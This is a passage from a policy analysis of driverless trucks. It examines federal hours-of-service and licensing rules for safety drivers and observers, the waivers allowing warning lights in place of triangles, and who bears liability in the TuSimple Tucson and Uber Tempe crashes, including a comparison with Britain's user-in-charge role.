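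Regulators have responded by requiring other ways of getting help. A developer testing without a driver in California has to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and explain to them how to approach, switch off and tow its trucks. Texas requires a similar plan and a support specialist who is available whenever the truck is running. This helps firefighters who need information, but a phone call can't move a truck that has broken down in a traffic lane. Emergencies are therefore a good reason to have someone aboard, but they don't show that anyone has to watch the road from the driver's seat, because a trained observer asleep in the back could meet most of the need.

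In its complaint, the union says self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 jobs held by employed truck drivers in California. A similar number of self-employed drivers could also be at risk, according to Bonk (2026) in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. The union says the DMV stated that the rules would eliminate no jobs.

The DMV may be right about the first year, when every test truck needs a driver and developers are hiring. But first-year hiring is a poor guide to what would happen to jobs if thousands of trucks had no one on board. The union gives no date for its figure, which is roughly the whole workforce. The figure also seems too high as a forecast of what these rules alone would do, since they exclude several kinds of freight.

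The R Street Institute notes that the early Teamsters drove horses, and that the union responded to motor vehicles by retraining its members and recruiting chauffeurs. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a motor truck still needed a driver, so a teamster could learn to be a trucker, whereas a driverless truck is meant to do without one. Some drivers could become technicians or remote assistants, but a company would have little reason to automate if it needed as many of these workers as it once needed drivers.

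ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* includes the reply that trucking companies struggle to find drivers, keep them and keep them safe, and that driverless trucks make all of this easier. If companies can't fill those jobs, the first driverless trucks may displace few people. That is less reassuring once driverless trucks outnumber the vacancies. High turnover may also reflect poor pay or conditions, which companies could improve without automation.

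A mandate would do more to keep people in cabs than to preserve their jobs as they are now. If the law required only a person who could help after a breakdown, a company might hire someone without a commercial license and pay them less. Requiring a supervising driver would do more for truckers' wages, but they would also have the tedious task of watching a machine for hours.

The cost of a mandate is mostly the wage that a company would otherwise save. At the $29 an hour that Waymo's trucking program offered test drivers in 2020, a four-hour run from Dallas to Houston costs about $116 in wages before benefits. A conventional truck already has a similar expense, so a mandate wouldn't make freight more expensive than it is today. But it would remove much of the reason to buy a self-driving truck, which also needs expensive sensors and computers. Supporters of a mandate can fairly answer that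 the saving isn't worth it if it leads to more crashes, but that argument depends on whether the person would prevent enough of them.

A company could recover some of the saving if the person on board were allowed to sleep while the truck drove overnight. Her pay would then cover a longer trip each day, but only if federal hours-of-service rules didn't count her time in the moving truck as driving.

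## When federal trucking rules count the time as driving

Federal hours-of-service rules count all the time a safety driver spends at the controls of a moving truck as driving, even if she never touches the wheel. If an observer sleeps in the berth behind her, that time probably counts as rest. An observer's time in the driver's seat could count as driving or as other work, and the FMCSA has not settled which.

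Whether the time counts as driving affects how far a company can send a truck with one person on board. The answers to similar questions determine whether that person needs a commercial license, a medical examination and drug tests, and whether she may pick up her phone.

### How the requirement for a driver disappeared

In September 2017 the FMCSA believed that its rules required a trained commercial driver "behind the wheel at all times", whatever automation the truck had, unless the agency had granted a waiver or exemption. By March 2018 it was reconsidering, because no rule expressly required a driver in that seat. In its 2019 notice the FMCSA dropped the requirement for trucks at Level 4 and above. It would no longer assume that these trucks had a human driver or any human on board, provided that a Level 4 truck stayed within its design domain.

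The agency changed how it interprets the rules but not their text, so rules about fatigue, phones and roadside warnings still refer to a "driver", even though a computer now drives some trucks.

FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023) repeated the existing rule that trucks at Level 3 and below must have a licensed human behind the wheel at all times, either driving or ready to take over. Whether federal rules require anyone in the cab therefore depends on the level the manufacturer assigns, and FMCSA's interpretation doesn't require a safety driver even in an unfinished Level 4 prototype.

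The FMCSA can still take action against a carrier whose truck operates unsafely, with or without a human on board. A company would take a legal risk by sending out an unready truck with no one on board, but the agency might not find out until something went wrong. In 2023 it asked whether carriers should have to notify it before they run Level 4 trucks in interstate commerce "without a human driver behind the wheel", and whether they should first have to show that they have suitable safety controls. Either requirement would let the agency review an operation before it starts, but it is unclear from the wording whether a carrier would have to give notice if an observer was behind the wheel.

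### At the controls, or responsible for them

49 CFR 395.2, as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, defines driving time as "all time spent at the driving controls" of a commercial motor vehicle in operation. The definition depends on where a person is and doesn't mention what she does there. For most of trucking's history this made no difference, because the person at the controls of a moving truck was driving it.

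Guidance from before automated trucks suggests that time in the driver's seat doesn't always count as driving. FMCSA's *Is time spent operating controls in a CMV to perform an auxiliary* (1997) covers trucks whose operators also lift containers or compact waste from that seat. If the operator can do this work while driving, all of it counts as driving time. If she can't, she may log it as on duty but not driving. By analogy, an observer at the wheel seems to be driving, since nothing physically prevents her from taking over. But the analogy is loose, because the operator in the guidance is the truck's only possible driver.

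Under the FMCSA's 2019 scheme, how people log their time depends on their responsibility as well as their position. Work without responsibility for taking control is logged as on duty, not driving. Someone operating the truck remotely would log driving time, while someone in the sleeper berth could normally log rest, as a team driver does while a colleague drives.

A safety driver is easy to classify because she is at the controls and responsible for using them. TuSimple logged its drivers as driving whenever the truck moved, which fits both the definition and the 2019 scheme.

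The software technician has no controls and no responsibility for taking over, so the technician's time is on duty, not driving. The federal limits restrict how long someone can work before driving but don't restrict other work, so they may hardly affect this person. A technician who never drives could sit through a 16-hour test day without breaking them. But if the technician has a CDL and wants to swap seats with the safety driver, the hours spent in the right-hand seat count toward those limits.

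An observer in the driver's seat is driving if we go by where she sits but not if we go by what she is responsible for, and there are reasonable arguments for both readings. One reason to go by her seat is that the definition in section 395.2 is a binding rule, while the 2019 scheme is only a preliminary view. A roadside inspector can also see where she is sitting but not what her employer told her. But the limits exist to stop tired people from driving, and a tired observer endangers no one if the truck really doesn't depend on her.

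Under current rules, a cautious carrier should log the observer's time as driving. Responsibility would be a better test for a future rule, but it would be easier to abuse. A company could rename its safety drivers "observers" and keep them in the seat past the driving limit. The FMCSA would therefore need to check whether the company's safety case works without them.

An observer in the sleeper berth avoids the conflict only if she is resting. On-duty time generally includes all time in a truck except rest in the berth, so an observer who monitors the trip from there on a tablet is still on duty. Under the sleeper-berth provisions in eCFR's *Scope of rules in this part*, a team driver can also count up to three hours in the passenger seat as off duty, but only directly before or after at least seven hours in the berth.

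### Three runs in a day

Suppose the woman from Dallas comes on duty at 5:00 a.m. and spends half an hour inspecting the truck. She then makes three four-hour runs between Dallas and Houston, with half an hour between runs, and arrives at 6:30 p.m. The truck has been moving for 12 hours. (The example assumes that the freight counts as interstate commerce, which it can even on a trip within Texas if it is on its way to or from another state.)

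A truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours in a work shift. If her time in the seat counts as driving, she reaches the limit at 5:30 p.m., about 60 miles before the end of the last run. If it counts as other work, she hasn't used any of her 11 hours and can finish the trip.

A separate rule limits driving to a 14-hour window, which opens when she starts work and keeps running during inspections and short breaks. Here the window closes at 7:00 p.m., after which she may not drive until she has had 10 consecutive hours off duty. She finishes half an hour before it closes, but if each stop had taken an hour, the truck would have arrived at 7:30 p.m., and as a safety driver she would have broken both limits.

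If her time as an observer didn't count as driving, she could stay in the seat after 7:00 p.m., because the window restricts only driving. But if a sensor failed at 7:15 and the truck pulled onto the shoulder, she couldn't legally drive it to Houston. The rules allow up to two extra hours for adverse conditions, such as unforeseen bad weather, but a failed sensor probably wouldn't qualify. Aurora's first observers, who were there partly to finish trips by hand, would have had to keep track of the window even if none of their time in the moving truck counted as driving.

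The weekly limits also count work other than driving. A driver may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight days, depending on the carrier's schedule. An observer who works five 13.5-hour days has been on duty for 67.5 hours. Under the 70-hour limit, she could work only two and a half more hours on the sixth day before she had to stop driving, unless she first took 34 consecutive hours off, which resets the count.

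Treating a safety driver's time as driving gives her some protection, but the federal 11-hour limit is a poor fit for her job. It lets her watch a truck drive itself for nearly three times as long as the four hours Uber allowed after the Tempe crash. If the research on vigilance is right, the FMCSA should consider a shorter limit for people who supervise automation, perhaps with more frequent breaks, instead of asking only whether the existing limit applies to them.

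### Licenses, medical exams, drug tests and phones

The FMCSA's preliminary view is that the CDL rules should cover anyone a company "may" rely on to control any aspect of the truck's operation on a public road. This includes the safety driver and an observer who is expected to drive the truck away from the shoulder after a breakdown, even if she spends the rest of the trip in the berth. She can need a commercial license for a trip on which she never drives. An observer who would only set out warning signs and wait for a tow truck probably wouldn't need one under federal rules.

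Some commenters on the FMCSA's 2018 request wanted a CDL endorsement for automated trucks, to show that the holder understands what the system can and cannot do. The agency agreed that this knowledge was critical but thought it too early for a standard test because developers' systems differed so much. A CDL therefore shows that a safety driver can handle a truck, but training her to supervise the software is still up to her employer.

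The FMCSA also thought that anyone responsible for taking control on a public road should meet the existing physical standards, which date from the late 1930s. It asked whether automation might justify relaxing them, for instance for a driver with an impaired limb. It thought anyone expected to take control should remain subject to drug and alcohol testing, including tests before employment, at random and after crashes.

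Federal rules prohibit texting and using a handheld phone while driving, with no exception for a person in the driver's seat who has chosen to rely on advanced technology. These rules clearly cover a safety driver. The FMCSA was inclined to keep them for operators of automated trucks, but it asked whether to amend them for someone who isn't actively controlling a Level 4 truck. Until it decides, an observer who answers a text from the driver's seat breaks the rules only if she counts as driving.

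The table applies the existing rules and the FMCSA's preliminary views to each role while the system is on.

| Person | Working hours | CDL, medical standards and drug tests | Handheld phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driving | Yes | Prohibited |
| Technician who never drives | On duty, not driving | Probably not | Probably allowed |
| Observer in the driver's seat | Driving by position; other work by responsibility | Yes, if she may have to drive at some point | Unclear |
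| Observer in the sleeper berth | Rest if she is resting; otherwise on duty, not driving | Yes, if she may have to drive at some point | Probably allowed |
| Remote driver | Driving | Yes | Probably prohibited |
| Remote assistant | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

In 2023 the FMCSA confirmed that the driver rules should also apply to remote drivers, but it treated the oversight of remote assistants as a separate question. If the agency applied the drivers' 11-hour limit to remote assistants, Aurora would have to shorten its assistants' 12-hour shifts.

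### A person and a machine as a driving team

Long-haul carriers sometimes put two drivers in one truck so one can sleep while the other drives. A Level 4 system could take the second driver's place. In FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations*, Jeff Loftus, who headed the technology division in the FMCSA's research office, said the agency expected companies to try this and then ask for exemptions from the hours rules.

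A lone driver in a conventional truck can drive for 11 hours and then has to rest for 10, so at 60 mph the truck covers 660 miles in 21 hours. If the truck drove itself while she slept, it could cover 1,260 miles in the same time. Her 10 hours in the berth would count as rest under the 2019 scheme, so she could start driving again the next morning.

This works only if the system can handle the whole night's route. If the truck reached the edge of its design domain at 3:00 a.m., the company would have to leave it parked until she finished resting or wake her, which could break the uninterrupted rest she needs before she may drive again. The truck would have to stop safely without her in either case, because waking her takes time.

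The FMCSA planned a study of such teams in 2023. Its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; New Information Collection*, describes a driving-simulator experiment with about 80 commercial drivers, along with questionnaires. The simulated truck would be Level 4, so it would never ask the human to take over, and it would not leave its design domain unless the human was driving. The agency wanted to measure the benefits and harms to safety, partly to help it judge requests for relief from the hours rules. The notice gives no findings.

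A simulator can show how well people drive after the automation has been driving. It is less suited to studying how well they sleep during a week in a moving truck, or whether a night in a moving berth leaves them as rested as a night in a parked one. Research on teams of human drivers, who already sleep in moving trucks, would be a useful comparison, though someone in those teams is always awake.

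If berth time already counts as rest, a company that lets its driver sleep needs no exemption for those hours. It would need one to keep her at the wheel for more than 11 hours on the grounds that the system does most of the driving. That request is much riskier, because she might have to drive or supervise while tired.

### Warning triangles without anyone to place them

The FMCSA's 2019 interpretation removed the need for a human driver, but at least one rule still required a person. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than a normal traffic stop, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, commonly known as reflective triangles, at set places in front of and behind it. Software can switch on the lights but can't put out the triangles.

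In 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked permission to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. They called the triangle rule "not feasible" for a truck with no one on board. They submitted two studies. In one, 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track and preferred the lights. In the other, Aurora recorded more than 7,000 vehicles passing its truck on Interstate 45 and found that similar proportions of motorists responded to the lights and to the triangles.

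Twenty-five comments were in favor, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral. Waabi argued that it is "extremely dangerous" to send a human driver out beside fast traffic with a triangle. The Amalgamated Transit Union answered that nobody had shown how the lights would perform around a blind corner, during an electrical fault or on a truck lying on its side. Waymo and Aurora replied that the lights could have backup power and would come on immediately, while triangles can take ten minutes to set out.

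In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the FMCSA denied the companies' request for a nationwide exemption covering the whole industry. The request did not specify the lights precisely, and the agency found too little evidence that the exemption would be as safe as the existing rule. It invited the companies to submit a narrower request.

Aurora got a temporary waiver in October 2025 and said it would drop a lawsuit from earlier that year, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. The waiver also let other carriers use the lights if they notified the FMCSA, and Kodiak did so. The last of these short waivers, FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran until October 9, 2026. By then the agency had granted a five-year exemption, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to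 replace warning triangles*. Autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association questioned whether the lights are safe enough.

Aurora reported no collisions while its trucks were stopped with the lights on, but the record is short. Its application, published in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), covers the waiver's first three months. In that time, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, but the lights were on for a total of less than 10 hours. With no crashes in 10 hours, we can be 95% confident only that they happen less than about once every three hours of flashing, which would still be a very high rate. The Interstate 45 study is more informative, although it measured how motorists reacted and not whether they crashed.

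During those three months Aurora still had observers or safety drivers in the driver's seat, so somebody was normally available to put out triangles. Aurora asked for the exemption to apply even when a human driver was present, and suggested that the FMCSA consider extending it to conventional trucks. Using lights instead makes sense if they work as well as triangles, because it would spare people a dangerous walk. But it would also remove one of the few jobs that a person on board could do better than the truck.

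The episode shows why the legal claim that a truck needs no human driver differs from the claim that it needs no human at all. Placing triangles requires neither a commercial license nor attention to the road, so a roadside worker riding in the back could have done it. A truck with no one on board could have met the FMCSA's definition of a driver and still been unable to comply with the agency's rules.

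### A bill, a strategy and an overdue proposal

Congress could settle some of this by statute. The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a House bill from Representative Vince Fong, would let Level 4 and Level 5 trucks operate in interstate commerce without a human driver on board or at a remote station. Its stated purpose includes overriding state laws that require a human occupant. It would probably override a permanent mandate like the one California's legislature has twice passed, and it might also conflict with California's rule requiring a test driver in the first stage of testing, at least for interstate freight.

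The bill would give the Department of Transportation until September 30, 2027 to clarify which rules apply only to humans. The rules on working hours, drug tests, logging devices, CDLs and physical fitness would not apply to an automated system, or to a truck running with its system on and "without a human driver on board". This is clear enough for a truck with no one on board, but the bill doesn't define "human driver". A carrier with an observer at the wheel could therefore be as unsure about her hours as it is now.

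The bill would also have approved the cab-mounted lights directly. The FMCSA was still approving them by exemption in October 2026, so the bill had apparently not become law by then.

The U.S. Department of Transportation set out its own plans on September 3, 2026, in *America Leads* (2026), a national strategy that focuses on fiscal years 2026 to 2030. Lockridge's *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026) explains that the strategy doesn't change any rules or authorize trucks to operate nationwide. The strategy leaves licensing and traffic law to the states and aims to encourage them to be more consistent, a gentler approach than the bill's.

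The important document for people in the cab is a proposed FMCSA rule on automated trucks. The federal rulemaking agenda scheduled it for August 2026, but the agency had not published it when the strategy came out, and the strategy gave no new date. The agency does not appear to have published it by early December. In 2018, the FMCSA planned to issue its first advance notice on the subject that December, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations (FMCSRs) Which May Be a Barrier*, but did not issue it until the following May.

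The proposal could change the rules on CDLs, driver qualifications, drug testing, vehicle equipment, inspections and how trucks operate. Lockridge doesn't include working hours in that list, though she names them among the questions about driverless trucks. If the FMCSA doesn't change section 395.2, carriers will still have to decide for themselves how to log an observer in the driver's seat.

Changes to truck design might eventually make the question moot. Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle design, has proposed to eliminate unnecessary manual controls from automated vehicles. A truck without a steering wheel or pedals would have no driving controls to sit at, so nobody on board could accumulate driving time under the present definition.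 But nobody on board could take over if the truck stopped on the shoulder, so carriers may want to keep manual controls while their trucks sometimes need a person to finish the trip.

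## Who answers for a crash when someone is on board

After a TuSimple truck hit a highway barrier in 2022, the company blamed the two people in the cab, and no regulator penalized the company. Prosecutors charged the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but not Uber. Neither case led to a trial, so American courts have said little about how to divide responsibility between a person on board and the companies behind the truck.

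### A turn command two and a half minutes old

On April 6, 2022, the TuSimple truck was traveling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. The automated system had disengaged a few minutes earlier, and the crew tried to switch it back on. The truck turned sharply left, and although the safety driver steered against the turn, it crossed another lane and the shoulder and hit a concrete barrier. The crash injured no one, although a pickup was close in the next lane.

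The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) described an internal company report, which said that someone in the cab hadn't properly rebooted the truck's self-driving system before engaging it. The system then executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the software should have erased. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in that time.

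TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. It also told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it didn't think it had to report the crash, because the automated system "was not in operation" during the 30 seconds before the truck hit the barrier. The company said the crew had tried and failed to engage the system, and that an uninitialized control unit had turned the wheel.

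If we accept that account, nobody was driving when the truck turned. The safety driver hadn't steered left, and the automated system was officially off. But TuSimple's equipment had turned the wheel. Whether that equipment counted as "in operation" matters much more for a federal reporting rule than for deciding whose mistake it was.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that it was misleading to blame the whole crash on human error. They said a safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and the truck should never turn that sharply at highway speed. They also said the truck shouldn't respond to a command even a couple of hundredths of a second old; the command in Tucson was about two and a half minutes old.

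TuSimple's own fix supports the researchers. The company changed the software so that nobody can engage the system unless it is fully functional. If a software check can stop a crew's mistake from steering the truck into a barrier, the lack of that check was one of the causes of the crash.

The crew does seem to have made a mistake, though. TuSimple said in a statement quoted by The Drive that "two operators" had re-engaged the system without completing all the necessary steps. A second person can catch a skipped step only if the procedure gives that person something to check. Phil Koopman, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, asked in Safe Autonomy's *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) whether the company had a two-person checklist for engaging the system and, if so, why the crew hadn't followed it.

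Koopman thought the safety driver had reacted as fast as anyone could realistically hope. According to the Journal, TuSimple's safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel didn't always shut the system off, and managers had dismissed their concerns. A company spokesman said TuSimple reviews the risks its employees raise. Nobody has shown that this fault contributed to the crash. But if the complaints were accurate, the company was relying on safety drivers who couldn't always take control by turning the wheel.

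TuSimple grounded its fleet and gradually changed its position. That August, its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told analysts, "I take responsibility for it", but still insisted that human error had caused the crash, as reported in FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. The company later acknowledged that both its computer system and the safety driver bore responsibility, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

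The FMCSA had opened a "safety compliance investigation" by late May 2022. TuSimple (2023) announced the following March that the agency had closed it without a penalty and that NHTSA had not opened an investigation of its own. We can't infer from the lack of a penalty how the FMCSA would have divided the fault between the crew and the company.

TuSimple's partner Navistar, which was going to build trucks around its system, apparently learned of the crash when the public did. In FreightWaves' *Truck Tech*, a Navistar vice president complained about the lack of transparency. Torc's chief executive said in the same article that Torc had changed its testing because of the crash, which suggests Torc saw more to it than two people at another company skipping a step.

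### The prosecution in Tempe

The prosecutor in Maricopa County, where the Uber crash happened, had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with the company. He passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighboring Yavapai County. In a letter dated March 4, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". That conclusion removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other criminal charges.

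Polk gave no reasons. A prosecutor usually has to tie a company's crime to the conduct and state of mind of particular people. That would likely have been difficult at Uber, where different people had probably decided to delay braking, switch off Volvo's emergency system and remove the second operator. Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who said the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" and revealed little about the liability of developers in future crashes.

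Polk also recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. In 2020 Maricopa County charged that person, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, a felony. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for any economic loss to the victims, but left open whether the offense would count as a felony or a misdemeanor.

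In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant caused a death, as they would for negligent homicide. But they do have to prove that the defendant knew about the risk and ignored it, whereas a negligent person may have failed to notice it. So Vasquez admitted to a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide requires, but not to causing a death.

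At the sentencing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defense answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was "not a question of if but when", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers also said she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, not watching the television show that was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If that was true, she still wasn't watching the road, but Uber's own messages had helped to distract her.

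Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she had caused the death or whether she had been driving. Rachel Mitchell, by then Maricopa County's prosecutor, said Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle", as Gizmodo reported. This is close to calling her the driver, but a statement to the press sets no precedent. Uber had settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this kept the courts from setting a precedent on liability.

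### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, people can blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the technology's good reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside.

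One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also not fixed a recurring problem with a clogged pipe.

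In another example, Elish describes certification rules under which an aircraft autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is formally at fault, even if people are bad at taking over at the last minute. TuSimple's report to NHTSA had much the same effect, because the company defined the automated system as not in operation, which left the crew's error as the only one.

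Elish expects operators to be wrongly blamed mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software and its manufacturer rather than the operators. Investigators had months to trace the fault before the story became widely known.

The Tucson crash only partly fits this pattern. TuSimple blamed its crew, though the safety driver had only an instant to stop a turn that the software should never have made. But the company was later blamed too, because a video leaked, reporters obtained the internal report, and outside engineers explained what TuSimple could have done. Someone in the cab had also skipped a step that was within their control.

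In Tempe the blame stayed with the operator. Days after the crash, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, and the operator was the only one prosecuted. The human-factors website Visual Expert called it inexplicable that the NTSB had ranked her inattention above Uber's failures, and argued that the term "automation complacency" blames a person's mental state when the circumstances deserve more attention. The NTSB's "probable cause" sounds like a legal verdict, though it isn't one, and by the time of her plea, news reports were calling her inattention the "main cause".

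But Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, and Vasquez had quite a lot, since she would have had time to act if she had been watching. Staying vigilant is hard, but that is a weak excuse for looking down as often as she did, less than an hour into a shift. Uber was paying her to watch because the car could not yet be trusted, so the prosecutor had a point.

Both criticisms can be right, because one party's fault doesn't clear the other. If a swimming pool cuts its lifeguards from two to one, and the remaining lifeguard is reading when a child drowns, we can blame the lifeguard for reading and the pool for its staffing. The Tempe case seems unfair because prosecutors charged only the person who had the least say in how Uber tested its cars.

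The case for blaming the person in the seat is considerably stronger in Tempe than in Tucson, whatever we think of the two companies. An attentive person in the seat would probably have saved the pedestrian's life in Tempe. In Tucson, the safety driver reacted quickly, but the truck still hit the barrier.

### One crash, five kinds of liability

Suppose an automated truck on Interstate 45 in Texas hits a stalled car at two in the morning and kills the person inside. The software saw the car but dismissed it as a false alarm. Anyone watching the road would have had eight seconds to brake, in which a truck at 65 mph covers about 760 feet. Five kinds of liability could follow, and they have different purposes and tests:

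- A traffic offense punishes a breach of the rules of the road. The penalty is usually small, and the statute decides who receives the ticket.
- Criminal negligence punishes a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough.
- An employer is normally liable for damage its employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong.
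- A company can also be negligent in its own right, for instance if it trains people badly, never checks whether they are watching, or puts immature software on the road.
- Product liability applies to a defective product. The victim usually has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer alternative, and may not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The table applies these general principles to the stalled car. States differ on the details, and no court appears to have decided a case like this involving an automated truck.

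| Route | Safety driver | Observer in the driver's seat | No one on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offense in Texas | Owner or authorization holder | Owner or authorization holder | Authorization holder |
| Criminal negligence | Safety driver, if she had badly neglected the road; possibly a company | Observer, only if she had a duty to act; possibly a company | Possibly a company or its managers |
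| Liability for an employee | Her employer, if she was careless | Her employer, if she had a duty and neglected it | An employer of careless staff elsewhere, such as a remote assistant |
| A company's own negligence | Poor training, supervision or software testing | Removing the safety driver too early; perhaps forbidding her to act | Removing the safety driver too early; poor remote support |
| Product liability | Maker of the defective system or truck | Same | Same |

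Having a person on board matters most for criminal liability. A safety driver who was watching a film is an obvious defendant, and a prosecutor can show a jury the video from the cab. With no one on board, a prosecutor would have to find the fault in months of engineering decisions, and nobody brought that kind of case against Uber. Developers that take out the safety driver therefore remove the person most likely to face charges, and prosecutors would probably struggle to charge anyone else.

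Liability for damages works differently. Suppose a jury awards the family $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the software, 15% to poor supervision and 25% to the safety driver's inattention. If the developer built the system and employed the driver, it would owe the full amount, because it is liable for her share as well as its own. If a trucking company had bought the truck and employed her, that company would owe $4 million for the supervision and her inattention, and the developer would owe $6 million for the software, in a state where each defendant pays only for its own share. Either way, the driver would probably pay little or nothing. California requires developers to show they can pay $5 million, which would cover only half of this award.

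In a civil case, blaming a safety driver does little to protect her own employer. It does more to protect a developer that sells trucks to other companies, because the developer can argue that the buyer's employee should have caught the mistake. The developer can't make that argument when the cab is empty, and it would look inconsistent making it about an observer after telling the public that she had no part in the driving.

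The strictest product liability rules generally apply to companies that sell or distribute a product. A developer that hauls freight in its own trucks may not have sold the system to anyone, in which case the family might have to rely on a negligence claim. As more trucking companies buy the technology, the same software error could become easier to sue over.

### When an observer sees the danger

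Now suppose the person in the driver's seat is an observer with Aurora's instructions, which give her no part in the driving. She notices the stalled car, realizes the truck isn't slowing down, and does nothing. Morally she ought to brake, but no American court appears to have decided whether the law requires her to.

Under the traditional rule, people have no duty to rescue a stranger, even when it would be easy. Someone on the roadside who sees a truck rolling toward a car can legally keep walking. The rule has exceptions for people who created the danger, took on the job of protecting others, or have a special relationship with the victim or with whoever poses the danger.

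A lawyer for the family could argue that an observer is very different from a bystander because her employer put her in the truck and she can stop it by pressing the brake. If she has a CDL and was expected to drive after a breakdown, the lawyer could add that she was part of the truck's operation all along. Texas law makes the automated system the operator, but that doesn't obviously cancel a duty that someone else in the cab may have under ordinary negligence law.

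Her lawyer could reply that nobody was relying on her. The developer had assumed in its safety case that she would do nothing, and her employer had told her to leave the driving to the system. An untrained person who grabs the wheel can also cause a crash that the system was about to avoid. A general duty to intervene would require observers to watch the road continuously, which would make them safety drivers.

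A court could reasonably compromise by requiring the observer to press the brake if she actually sees an obvious danger, but not to keep looking for one. Awkwardly, an observer who was asleep could never breach this duty, while one who was conscientiously watching the road could. Courts would also have to decide what she had noticed, and video from the cab might not show that.

The family would probably have a better claim against her employer. If the company had told observers never to touch the brake, a jury might well find that instruction unreasonable. It would be simpler for companies to tell observers in writing that they have no duty to watch but may brake if they see an emergency, and to train them to brake safely. Those instructions wouldn't bind a court, but they would give observers a clearer answer than American law does now.

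### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses part of this question by creating a legal role called the "user-in-charge". This is someone in a government-authorized vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so, while an approved self-driving feature is on. She commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle is driven, such as speeding or running a red light.

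For every other purpose she counts as the driver. She can still be guilty of being drunk or unlicensed, because the immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications. She also keeps her responsibilities if she climbs into the sleeper berth, because the Act treats her as the user-in-charge until someone else takes over or the feature switches off.

The immunity has limits. If the vehicle signals her to take control, she has a set period to do so. After that she can be liable for how the vehicle is driven, unless the offense results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with her not responding. She also loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the equipment to make the feature run where it isn't approved. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if she walks away from the vehicle. In a criminal case, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge.

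The Act also covers the moment of takeover, for which Texas has no special rule. If a truck is speeding when she takes the wheel, she isn't liable for a violation that results from what the truck did earlier, as long as she then drives as a careful and competent driver would. A rule like this would help a safety driver in the same position as TuSimple's driver, because her liability would depend on how well she responded rather than where the truck ended up.

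But a safety driver in a prototype wouldn't get the immunity, because it applies only to authorized vehicles. The Act also says that a vehicle isn't traveling "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. Unlike SAE International's levels, this definition depends on whether someone is supervising the vehicle at the time, which makes it more useful after a crash.

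An observer in the driver's seat could be a user-in-charge, depending on how the government had authorized the truck. The law firm SHMA explains that the government can also approve features that need no user-in-charge, which could let a truck travel with nobody on board. A licensed operator would then have to oversee the trip. With both kinds of feature, the company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives, so the public can still hold someone to account when a user-in-charge has immunity.

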